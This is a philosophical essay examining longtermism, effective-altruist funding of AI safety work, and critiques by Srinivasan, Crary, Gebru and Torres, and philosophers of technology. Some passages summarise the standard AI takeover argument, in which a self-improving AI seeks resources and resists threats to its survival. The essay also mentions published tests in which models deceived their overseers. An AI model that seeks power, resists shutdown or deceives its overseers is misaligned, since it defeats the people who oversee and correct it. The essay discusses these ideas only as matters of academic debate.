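The first column allows for very large possibilities, including conscious digital beings, and the middle column for a small chance that humans settle the solar system. The last column assumes that people stay on Earth for about a million years, which is typical for a mammal species. In that column, asteroid detection and pandemic prevention are both less cost-effective than bed nets, and only AI safety is more cost-effective. The AI estimate also has the least evidence behind it. Asteroid detection has a known cost, and the sky can be surveyed, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit that for AI safety there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on cost-effectiveness. For a reader who finds space settlement too speculative, the case for longtermism therefore rests entirely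 on the AI estimate.

These calculations give future people equal weight, however far away they are. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails with even a modest discount for time itself. If 100 trillion people are spread over a million years, at 100 million births a year, a 1% annual discount reduces them to the equivalent of about ten billion. Reducing extinction risk is then worth about 1,000 future lives and 800 present ones, and malaria prevention is again the better option. Greaves and colleagues make an intuitive case against discounting by asking whether you would save one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, all else being equal. Almost all philosophers agree that the date shouldn't matter. Economists are more divided, and in a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, only 38% accepted a zero rate.

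Person-affecting views are a more serious challenge, since on those views extinction wrongs nobody by preventing future births. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an AI catastrophe needn't cause extinction. A machine that took power, or a dictator who used one, might run a huge civilisation for a very long time, and improving the lives of its people would be good on most person-affecting views too. The exceptions are narrow versions that rule out comparing futures containing different people. Greaves and MacAskill find those versions implausible for that reason.

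This reply is clever, but it changes the example. The 10 million expected lives came from preventing extinction, and a funder with a person-affecting view would have to replace that figure with an estimate of how much better life would go under one all-powerful AI than under another. Greaves and MacAskill also accept that such a future might be inhabited mostly by AIs, so the reply partly relies on AIs having moral status.

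Even if reducing extinction risk is better, the funder may have no duty to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal cost is fairly small and the action violates no serious moral constraint, such as a ban on killing. They say that choosing between charities meets these conditions. Some philosophers reply that tiny benefits to each of very many people can't add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill point out that we think people should vote, or fight in a just war, although each voter or soldier does very little for anyone in particular. They acknowledge in a footnote that these cases don't involve giving up the chance to save many identified people. This difference matters because the malaria money would save 2,000 actual children, even if the donor never learns their names.

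### Acting without knowing which moral view is right

A funder may be unsure whether possible people count and still have to spend the money this year. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord examined the problem in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), and MacAskill and Ord defended one solution in a paper the same year, both on the Global Priorities Institute's publication list. The rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an action. You multiply each theory's score for the action by your confidence in the theory, and add up the results:

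EC(a) = Σ C(T) × CW(a, T)

Here C(T) is your confidence in theory T, and CW(a, T) is the choiceworthiness of action a according to T. A funder might be 90% confident that only present people count and give the remaining 10% to the total view. Malaria prevention scores 2,000 on both theories. Reducing extinction risk scores 800 on the first and 10,000,000 on the second, so its expected score is 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 1,000,720. The funder should therefore choose to reduce extinction risk, despite being 90% confident that the theory favouring it is wrong. Reducing extinction risk scores higher as long as the funder gives the total view more than about a one in 8,300 chance of being right.

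Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the rule, since it lets the theory with the biggest numbers dominate even if the funder barely believes it. The sum also assumes that both theories measure value in the same units, which is plausible here because both count lives. It is much harder to add expected lives to the verdicts of a theory that only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden. Some philosophers have suggested rescaling the theories so that none wins simply by using larger numbers. Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a bargaining approach, which treats the theories like parties negotiating over what to do. Even a party with very high stakes then usually has to leave the others something.

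### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Large numbers also dominate within a single moral theory. This leads to fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of something enormous over any certain good. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

Avoiding fanaticism is difficult. Beckstead and Thomas consider a sequence of gambles. Suppose the first saves 1,000 people for certain and the next has a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Each later gamble multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces the chance of success by a hundredth of its value. Each step looks like an improvement, because hardly anyone would refuse ten times the benefit for such a small loss of probability. But after 2,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and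 B is better than A, then C is better than A), then the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

A funder who rejects that fanatical conclusion has to accept something else that sounds absurd. They must either give up transitivity or hold that, at some step, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas call theories of the second kind timid and show that they imply extreme risk aversion in some cases. Timid theories can also make the right choice depend on facts that the choice can't affect, such as how well things are going in a distant part of the universe.

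Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the relevant chances aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people who wear helmets for it aren't considered fanatical. On their estimate, $1 billion of AI work has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times the cyclist's risk. A gift of $10,000 would have only a one in ten billion chance, and they concede that the worry about fanaticism may be reasonable for individual donors. The $10 million in the example falls in between, with a chance of one in ten million. That is roughly the risk of dying on a 50-mile drive, for which most people wear a seat belt.

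The comparison with seat belts is helpful up to a point. The small risks of driving add up, so wearing a belt over a lifetime has a reasonable chance of saving your life. By this estimate, a foundation that spends $1 billion on AI risk over several decades still has only a one in 100,000 chance of making the difference, so its luck does not average out as a driver's does.

### Cluelessness and made-up numbers

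Some philosophers object that we are clueless about the long-term effects of what we do. The simplest version is that any action, even a shopping trip, changes who meets whom and so who is later born, perhaps including a future tyrant. Greaves and MacAskill accept this but say these effects cancel out in expectation, because the trip is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one. Work on AI safety, unlike a shopping trip, has an intended effect, and Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that this work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

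However, a grant could also backfire. In 2021, Greaves and colleagues named OpenAI as one of two organisations doing useful work on giving AI systems the right values, but the company arguably also sped up the race to build them. Suppose a grant has a chance p of preventing a catastrophe and a chance q of causing one. Its value is then (p − q) multiplied by the number of lives at stake. Counting more future people makes this value larger in magnitude but doesn't change its sign, so it doesn't help a funder who has no idea whether p is bigger than q decide whether to make the grant.

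History is another reason for caution. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. We could be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill recommend including a catch-all category for possibilities nobody has thought of, and add that a choice can be rational given what people know now even if later generations see that it was wrong. This is a fair defence of the medieval donor's rationality, but it is less reassuring to donors who want their money to do good.

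The probabilities are fairly rough. Greaves and MacAskill reached one in 100,000 by multiplying two guesses. The first is that an AI catastrophe this century has at least a 0.1% chance, which they chose as a cautious figure because the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. The second is that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, and they cite no survey or model for this. They also test their result against less favorable assumptions. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion preventing only 0.001% of such catastrophes, $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bed nets. They consider that combination unreasonable, although they grant that the issue is contentious.

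Many epistemologists think that with so little evidence, a funder should hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one. In the $10 million example, reducing extinction risk beats malaria prevention if the chance of success is above one in 50 billion. If a funder's range runs from one in a trillion to one in a million, it doesn't determine which option is better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range extends low enough to overturn their conclusion, but they are less confident of this than of their answer to people who use a single probability.

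Other donors dislike bets with unknown odds. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the right choice for such a donor depends on what she wants to be sure about. If she wants to be sure that she personally achieved something, she should buy bed nets. But if she is worried about how the world will turn out, the odds of extinction are already very uncertain, and paying to reduce them needn't add to that uncertainty. That seems right for someone who is mainly altruistic, though plenty of donors also want to know that their money made a difference.

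Some effective altruists share the discomfort. One, interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues, preferred to donate to malaria charities and called the expected values behind longtermism "kind of like magic numbers". Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure of the numbers could fund research into them, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. The first suggestion is sensible, but it would mean more funding for work like theirs.

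### How Open Philanthropy divided its money

A funder that believed the 5,000-to-one result would stop buying bed nets, but Open Philanthropy never stopped. Karnofsky, its co-founder and former chief executive, explained this in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by its practice of putting substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morals and method that favours one kind of giving.

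Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy and for putting all the money into the best bet. By his estimate, campaigns to free hens from cages improved hens' lives for about one cent per hen-year, whereas GiveWell's top charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if hens don't matter at all, they do none. The two uses of money would be about equally good only if a hen's year mattered about 1/10,000 as much as a person's, which would be a coincidence.

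Karnofsky's first reason for diversifying was that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. For example, one of ten worldviews might be five times as good as each of the others, with a standard grant to any of those others achieving one unit of good. Putting all ten grants into the best would then achieve 5 × 2 = 10 units, while giving one to each would achieve 5 + 9 = 14, so diversifying would maximise expected value. As Karnofsky said, the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, which the longtermist arithmetic implies. He thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in value, partly because he doubted the whole method of modelling expected value, a kind of uncertainty he found hard to express formally.

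Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew who would be rich, an idea he adapted from John Rawls's veil of ignorance. They might agree that whoever ended up with a fortune would give some of it to the causes the others cared about most. If diminishing returns work as he guessed, the rich person's own cause loses about half of what it might have gained, while the others gain a great deal. Funding several causes also had practical advantages, including staff who knew several fields and could move money quickly if the funder changed its mind. He didn't recommend any of this to people giving away $100,000 a year or less.

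Hits-based giving, which Karnofsky described the same year, is closer to ordinary expected-value reasoning. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough, on the theory that a few enormous successes would make up for many failures. For example, nine failures and one success worth 20 produce more value than ten safe projects worth one each. This approach departs from the habit of funding only work that has strong evidence or expert approval. Karnofsky named AI risk as a cause in which the funder would probably have no impact. Spreading money across several causes made it more likely that at least one would succeed, and easier to judge whether the approach was working.

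The funder still works this way. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving said that it divides its resources across several broad approaches, each based on a different worldview. A month later, its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced another large commitment to global health, on top of more than $1 billion already pledged. At $5,000 a life, $175 million would save 35,000 people. By the longtermist calculation, the same money spent on AI would be worth 175 million expected lives, so Coefficient Giving can't have ranked causes by that calculation alone.

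Defenders of formal philosophy can fairly claim some of the credit for this restraint. Economists and analytic philosophers developed the ideas of diminishing returns, moral uncertainty and the veil of ignorance, and a funder unfamiliar with them might have chosen whichever option had the highest estimated value. But Karnofsky knew of MacAskill's framework for moral uncertainty and wasn't sure how useful it was. In 2016 the funder mostly relied on judgment. His staff compared grants roughly with cash transfers to poor people, or asked whether a grant would strengthen the community of people working on a cause. His doubts could equally have been a reason to fund more research, since GPI didn't exist yet.

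### Premises that others can check

Defenders also value formal arguments because they are easy to attack. In the standard case for AI takeover, an AI as capable as a human could design better versions of itself and soon be far more capable. It would then seek resources and resist threats to its survival, because resources and survival help with almost any goal, and people would be unable to stop it. A critic can reject one step without disputing the rest, as Thorstad did with runaway self-improvement and Gallow did with the claim about resources. Thorstad also challenged how much value longtermists place on preventing extinction by asking what happens if the risk stays high for many centuries. Other philosophers disputed the mathematical arguments about how a rational machine must behave. A warning that AI threatens human dignity is harder to correct, because it is less clear what would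 make it false.

Checking an estimate works best when there are facts to check it against. In 2009 Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group, published an estimate of how cost-effective it was to treat children for parasitic worms. Taillandier and colleagues report that the group revised the figure in 2012, after reviewers found significant errors in the source it had relied on. The mistake could be found because the number was written down and because deworming drugs had been tested in trials. No trial could test the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. A philosopher can see exactly where the argument uses that number and still have no means of improving it.

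This lack of evidence is part of the defence. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, no machine came close to the abilities he was worried about, so experimenters had nothing to test. People could either reason from concepts and general principles or wait until such machines existed, when it might be too late to make them safe. The argument is good for those years, at least about machines that surpass humans, but it has weakened as researchers have gained capable systems to study directly. It also supports conceptual work in general, not formal work in particular. A historian of bureaucracy or a theorist of domination could also have thought about machines that nobody had built, starting from what institutions do with new means of control.

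## The critical theorists' case that the money chose a philosophy that suited it

Critical theorists argue that donors' own wealth helps explain why they paid decision theorists rather than historians of bureaucracy. Great fortunes, they say, come out of existing economic arrangements, as Dustin Moskovitz's came from Facebook and Jaan Tallinn's from Skype. A philosophy that asks how an individual donor can do the most good doesn't examine those arrangements, because its question arises only once the donor has the money. On this view, people who have done well under the arrangements will find that philosophy appealing. Their money then pays for institutes and jobs, and eventually the philosophy gains the authority of an established field.

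Nobody in this story has to lie or take a bribe. Suppose a hundred young philosophers hold a wide range of views, and a donor pays for posts for the ten whose work he finds useful. Fifteen years later those ten have students and a journal, while many of the others have left philosophy. The balance of opinion has shifted, although not one of the hundred changed their mind. (The claim that critics of the field came under pressure, which the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have made, is a separate charge.)

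Hardly anyone disputes where the fortunes came from, and grant records list what the money paid for. Critics still have to show that the philosophy leaves the economy unexamined and that donors like it for that reason.

### Ideology and instrumental reason

The Frankfurt School uses "ideology" to mean a body of belief that helps an unjust arrangement continue, usually by making it look natural or by keeping people from discussing it. One example is the belief that people are poor because they are lazy. Employers who pay low wages benefit from this belief, but they may hold it sincerely, and so may some of their workers. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Raymond Geuss separated three grounds for objecting to such a belief, each of which a critic has to show separately: it is false or badly supported, it helps sustain domination, or people hold it from motives they couldn't comfortably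 admit.

The Frankfurt School also attacked what it called instrumental reason. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer distinguished reasoning about the means to an end from reasoning about which ends are worth having. He thought modern industrial societies had become extremely good at choosing means and had nearly given up reasoning about ends, which people now treated as matters of taste. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, he and Theodor Adorno connected this habit to trade. They argued that a market makes unlike things comparable by giving each a price, and that people who live by markets come to see everything, including one another, as quantities to manage.

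The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, looks like a good example. It counts a year in full health as 1 and a year of illness as some fraction. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan compares two treatments in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. Antiretroviral drugs raise a 40-year-old AIDS patient's quality of life by 0.4 for five years and add five more years at 0.9, a gain of 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 adds 0.6 for 50 years, or 30 QALYs, so the cure ranks higher. But the weights depend on whom you ask. People on dialysis rate their own lives at 0.56, while people who don't need it guess 0.39. Srinivasan points out that the patients may know better, or may have forgotten how much better life was before.

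Effective altruists don't fit Horkheimer's description perfectly, though, because they argue about ends, fairly obsessively, in population ethics. His followers could answer that this debate only covers ends that can be measured on a scale, but that is a narrower complaint than saying that nobody thinks about ends any more.

### Silence about the economic system

Srinivasan mainly complains that MacAskill says so little about why people are poor. The word "oppression" appears once in his book. He doesn't address debt, war or the exploitation of labour, and he promotes giving as a 99%-off sale. Effective altruism, she writes, "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it".

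Her best evidence is how MacAskill changed Peter Singer's argument. In 1972 Singer compared people who buy luxuries instead of helping the distant poor to someone who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean. Taken literally, this means comfortable people should give away almost everything they don't need. MacAskill kept the reasoning but asked people to start with 10% of their income. A critic will notice that he dropped the part donors would have found hardest to accept. But a 10% pledge may simply raise more money, since more people will sign it, and Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have pledged to give away most of their fortune. Their pledge still doesn't address how they made the money or why they should decide where it goes.

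Srinivasan also shows how the method can favour conventional politics without anyone intending it. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to stand for Parliament. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs, and he combined those odds with the resources an MP controls to put the expected value of her running at £8 million. Anti-capitalist revolutionaries have no comparable track record, so it's hard to see how anyone could make the same estimate for them, and an adviser who needs one will tend to recommend established careers.

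Alice Crary (2021) found a similar tendency among animal charities. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* examines the nine organisations that received the top two ratings for 2019 from Animal Charity Evaluators, an effective altruist group. At least eight worked on farmed animals; six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two concentrated on structural change. The evaluator explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term effects. Crary thinks such ratings draw money away from groups whose work is hard to measure, such as vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the US that work through churches and local markets.

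Srinivasan herself offers a good reply on behalf of effective altruists, which is that a movement committed to whatever does the most good could in principle back a revolution. She adds that Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx while he wrote *Capital*, a reasonable example of earning to give. Jeff Sebo and Singer have argued that effective altruists should assess social movements too, with help from history and political theory. Some of the money already goes to political causes. Srinivasan mentions advocacy on immigration and factory farming, and Taillandier and colleagues include criminal justice reform among the areas Open Philanthropy funded in 2018. Others reply that capitalism may be the least bad system available, and that it's reasonable to relieve suffering within it until someone finds a better one.

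The opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism the writer had seen in some time. This counts a little against Crary's claim that most champions of effective altruism behave as if they had no serious critics, although welcoming criticism is much easier than changing course in response.

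In his 2022 book, MacAskill wrote that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls this talk of systemic change empty rhetoric, because MacAskill's practical advice was still to donate to effective nonprofits. That seems harsh, since one of those nonprofits might be campaigning against Shell.

Crary's deeper objection is that effective altruists couldn't assess social change properly even if they tried. They approach morality from what the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, setting aside everyone's particular standpoint. Crary calls this a god's-eye view, and many philosophers call it "the view from nowhere", after Thomas Nagel. She argues that much of what matters morally is invisible from there. If a manager jokes about how easily he could replace someone, a recording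 would capture only the joke, but a colleague who knows the office's history would hear a threat. If injustice is generally like this, assessors who set such knowledge aside will miss it, even with better metrics. Crary also follows Philippa Foot, who held that promoting other people's wellbeing is one moral aim among others, such as giving people what they are owed. On Foot's view, there is no single quantity called "the most good" for charities to maximise.

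This is a serious argument about how people recognise injustice, but it doesn't show that we can't compare ways of ending it. Crary makes such comparisons herself. She allows that welfare reforms might hasten the end of factory farming or might help it to survive, and she expects campaigns to have a better chance if the campaigners understand the economics of meat. These are claims about consequences, and an effective altruist could accept all of them and use the history of agriculture to help choose between campaigns.

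The argument is not against analytic philosophy in general either. Crary draws on Foot, Elizabeth Anscombe and Bernard Williams, who all belong to the analytic tradition. If donors did choose a philosophy that suited them, they chose one analytic school over others that would have been more awkward for them.

### Extinction and very large numbers

Srinivasan worried that people could get the answer they wanted from a calculation by using big enough numbers. In 2015 effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters, where much of the talk was about human extinction. Nick Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity settles space and uploads minds to computers. Srinivasan reports the usual conclusion that, even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth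 a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives.

Those inputs give 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives, which is 10²¹ times a billion. The published ratio is too small by a factor of ten billion, yet correcting it doesn't change the conclusion, so it is fair to ask what such a calculation measures. Greaves and MacAskill use a far smaller figure of 100 trillion future people. The favoured remedy was more money for AI research, so people who had made their fortunes from computers heard that humanity's survival depended on their own field. Srinivasan names Peter Thiel, Tallinn and Elon Musk among the main donors to research on extinction risks.

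AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, makes a related argument in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025). It objects that "large hypothetical numbers" draw attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. This especially disadvantages rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would produce a greater total benefit. Because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, a framework that prioritizes preventing it looks neutral, while moral views that don't produce numbers lose influence.

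In Loi and colleagues' most useful example, human rights violations could erode democracy, weaker democracies could fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but think longtermists neglect it because it involves more steps and is harder to model. They admit that this bias needs empirical study. Longtermists would have to take the example seriously because it appeals to their own goal.

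The paper is weaker where Loi and colleagues say that expected utility theory ideally works with objective probabilities, such as the frequencies of coin flips, whereas forecasts of advanced AI are personal judgments. Leonard Savage built a standard version of the theory on personal degrees of belief in 1954.

Loi and colleagues also explain why companies might like to talk about extinction. They argue that the worry costs a company nothing in the near term, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. But this leaves out precautions such as long safety tests, delayed releases and limits on training, which would all reduce revenue well before anyone knew whether the danger was real. The explanation therefore works best for companies that talk about extinction and do very little about it.

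Climate change is a harder case for longtermists. MacAskill and Toby Ord rank it below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone. Ord accepts that environmental damage could cause political instability and so make other catastrophes more likely, and Crary asks why that should make it less urgent. She suspects that AI gets priority because it looks like a problem that longtermists' own tools can address. She notes that MacAskill and Ord discuss only climate remedies that leave the economy as it is, such as clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements. Another explanation, compatible with hers, is the neglectedness test, since climate already attracts far more money than AI safety did when they were writing.

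### The lineage of artificial general intelligence

In a 2024 paper, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres ask why anyone wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level abilities in most or all domains. They trace much of the motivation to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which the *TESCREAL* page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, spells out as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology, and Extropians were an optimistic branch of them. Singularitarians expect runaway growth in machine intelligence, cosmists look to space, and Rationalists are the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning.

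Gebru and Torres argue that the racism and ableism of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures.

Crary (2026) traces one line of descent in more detail in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk she gave in April 2026. She starts with Bostrom, who joined an Extropian email list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2002 he coined the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's potential. She takes that potential to mean humanity's development into something posthuman. In her account, he then recast these ideas as utilitarian arguments that analytic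 philosophers would recognise. Ord and MacAskill later wrote well-known books on longtermism that don't mention transhumanism.

Crary goes too far in concluding that longtermism came before effective altruism. Her history shows that Bostrom had longtermist ideas early, but not that people who began by comparing malaria charities got their ideas from him.

Crary also traces effective altruism to neoclassical economics, which she thinks treats the economy as if it had no ethical or ecological foundations. In her account, effective altruists combine this picture with a morality of maximising returns, and so come to regard all good giving as a kind of investment. This leaves out the violent history of how some people got rich. A month earlier, at the Oxford Union, she had grouped AI companies that claim to safeguard humanity with oil companies that advertise their concern for polar bears (Crary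 2026, *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*).

Many people object that TESCREAL lumps different views together. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything. Someone who buys bed nets to prevent malaria needn't have any opinion about settling other galaxies. Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, has criticised longtermists for their focus on extinction. A shared history is also a poor predictor of people's views. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were both on the Extropian list, but Yudkowsky now wants to halt the AI research that Kurzweil looks forward to.

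The grouping is easier to defend as a claim about movements than about their members. Globaia, in notes on the paper, points out that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the movements. But a claim about movements is also harder to test, because an AI researcher who rejects eugenics no longer counts as evidence against it.

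The ancestry of these ideas proves little by itself. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and pioneered the statistics of correlation, which sociologists use to study racial inequality. Gebru and Torres also claim that the old attitudes have survived. Evidence for that has to come from how AI companies and their products treat people now.

### Interviews, forums and prizes

Most of these critics work from books and public statements, but Taillandier and colleagues also interviewed the people involved. They combined three studies they had begun separately, then did more interviews for the joint paper.

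| Subject | Original study | Original interviews | Added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected tropical diseases | 2013–2017 | 55 | 5 |
| Cultured meat | 2010–2023 | 76 | 20 |
| Transhumanism, existential risk and AI safety | 2016–2021 | 46 | 15 |

That makes 217 interviews, along with documents and, for cultured meat, direct observation. Many of the interviewees were scientists or officials with no attachment to effective altruism. The researchers on tropical diseases chose their first interviewees deliberately and found others through them. This is a good way to learn how a field works, but it can't show how common an opinion is.

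The funder's main difficulty with AI safety was a lack of experts. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the small organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, partly because few people in a position to judge its work had endorsed it. Open Philanthropy changed its position in 2015, after informal conversations with researchers and investors. By then Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or the institute's staff. Taillandier and colleagues compare this to an entrepreneur's reliance on intuition.

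This episode supports the critics' account of how money creates authority. If a funder decides that a field has no experts and then pays to produce some, those experts' later agreement with the funder isn't independent confirmation. But a philosopher also influenced the funder. Karnofsky said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had helped to change his mind, and the large grants came afterwards.

Other interviewees fit the four steps less well. A computer science student had resisted the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, until he began thinking about population ethics. A professor said he avoided AI safety because working on it would lose him the funding that supported his students. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the movement's leaders had lost touch with other members by turning towards extinction risks.

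Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists do tend to treat markets and gifted entrepreneurs as the best route to social change. Cultured meat is the clearest example. Its backers hope to spare animals without changing anyone's moral views, because they expect consumers to switch once it is as cheap and tasty as conventional meat. But the researchers also found egalitarian hopes, donors on average incomes and constant disagreement over priorities. They attribute the turn towards AI to struggles between people with different moral and economic expectations rather than to the logical development of a doctrine. The preferences of rich men alone don't explain those struggles very well.

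Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge, in research that she presented at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). They analysed four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These reinforce one another. A student might meet the arguments on a forum, follow the career advice into an AI company, cite a forecast to explain why the work is urgent, and enter a contest on a question that a funder has set. Members then spread through industry, universities and policy organisations and take the community's assumptions with them.

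Ahmed and her colleagues' analysis helps explain how a small group's ideas spread so widely. It doesn't show that the ideas are wrong, and they didn't examine parallel communities in depth. Economists, for example, also have working papers, prizes and career advice. To show that AI safety's habits distort its conclusions, a researcher would have to compare how different fields treat dissent. The Center for AI Safety's fellowship, for instance, funded dissent when it paid for attacks on several of the field's favourite arguments.

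### What the origin of a belief can show

Tim Crane's objection to explaining philosophy by its social origins applies here too. How Moskovitz made his money has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. But Crary doesn't rely on origins alone, because she first argues that longtermism is a bad moral theory and then uses the money to explain its success. Her explanation depends on that first argument, since the success of a good theory would be less puzzling.

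That first argument has gaps. Crary wants to dissolve the puzzles of population ethics rather than solve them, because she thinks they only arise for people who treat morality as calculation. But a government's family or climate policy affects how many people will live and who they will be, and the government has to choose a policy even if it calculates nothing. In her 2026 talk, Crary also doubted that language models could become agents, on the grounds that agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. But a program could carry out a harmful plan without that ability.

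Ideology critique can still make two claims that survive Crane's objection. One is about function. A belief may be true and still protect the powerful, as when a company's sincere warnings about future machines distract regulators from what it's doing now. The other is about evidence, and formal epistemologists are well placed to state it. Say you are 50% confident in a view and then learn that most of the philosophers working on it agree with it. If they would agree 80% of the time when such a view is true and 20% of the time when it is false, you should now be 80% confident. But if donors mostly hire philosophers who already lean that way, they might agree 70% of the time even when the view is false. Your confidence should then rise only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. (The percentages are invented.)

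Learning about the money removes most of the support that researchers' agreement gave the view, but it gives you no reason to think the view is false. You would then have to look at the arguments. Critics' agreement also counts for less, because humanities departments and radical journals select people for their opinions too.

If donors favour this philosophy because it suits them, they should also lose interest in it when it starts to threaten their business. The evidence is mixed. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found and Musk helped to fund, called on AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. That call is hard to explain if the philosophy existed only to protect the industry. But Musk signed the letter and founded xAI in the same year, which suggests that a donor can support the philosophy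 without letting it interfere with his business.

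## The case from philosophy of technology that tools reshape the people who use them

Even if every donor were disinterested, philosophers of technology would object to the usual picture of AI risk, in which an agent with the wrong goals escapes human control. They ask what happens when a system does exactly what its makers and buyers wanted. Cars have no goals and mostly worked as intended, yet people rebuilt their cities around them, moved far from their jobs and stopped letting children play in the street.

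AI safety researchers have paid some attention to how tools change their users, and some now study how people could gradually lose influence to AI without any machine seizing power. But the formal work that donors funded is mostly about an imagined agent and its preferences. Philosophers of technology start with the users, though they disagree about how much anyone can change the outcome.

### Heidegger on things and people as resources

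The most sweeping version of this argument is in Martin Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954). Heidegger accepted the ordinary view that technology is a means to an end, but thought it shallow because technology also affects how things appear to us. An old wooden bridge leaves the Rhine much as it was, while a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of power. He thought modern technology turns everything into what he called standing reserve, meaning stock kept ready for use. This includes forests, rivers and even people, who become "human resources". The danger, for Heidegger, is that people who see everything this way forget there are other ways to see things.

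Suppose a company records its support calls to train a model. An employee spends twenty minutes with a widower who can't bring himself to close his late wife's account. The company logs this as one overlong call and one useful transcript. The system has worked as intended, and the model may learn to handle such calls kindly. Heidegger's worry is that her manager, and eventually the employee herself, will find it hard to describe the conversation in any other way.

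Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, extends this approach to language models, which he regards as a kind of intelligence without a mind. He thinks nothing matters to them, so he doubts they would invent goals of their own, and he thinks many doom scenarios borrow from films. He finds it more plausible that they could pick surprising subgoals while pursuing the goals people gave them. This concedes more than he suggests, since the standard argument for AI takeover needs only harmful subgoals. He also says the only empirical basis he could find for apocalyptic fears was the appearance of unplanned abilities, such as writing code. But by the end of 2024, before his book came out, researchers had published tests in which models deceived their overseers.

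### Winner on designs that settle political questions

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes two ways in which a technology can be political. Sometimes the design or arrangement of a device settles a dispute within a community. Other technologies seem to require particular political relationships, or at least to fit well with them.

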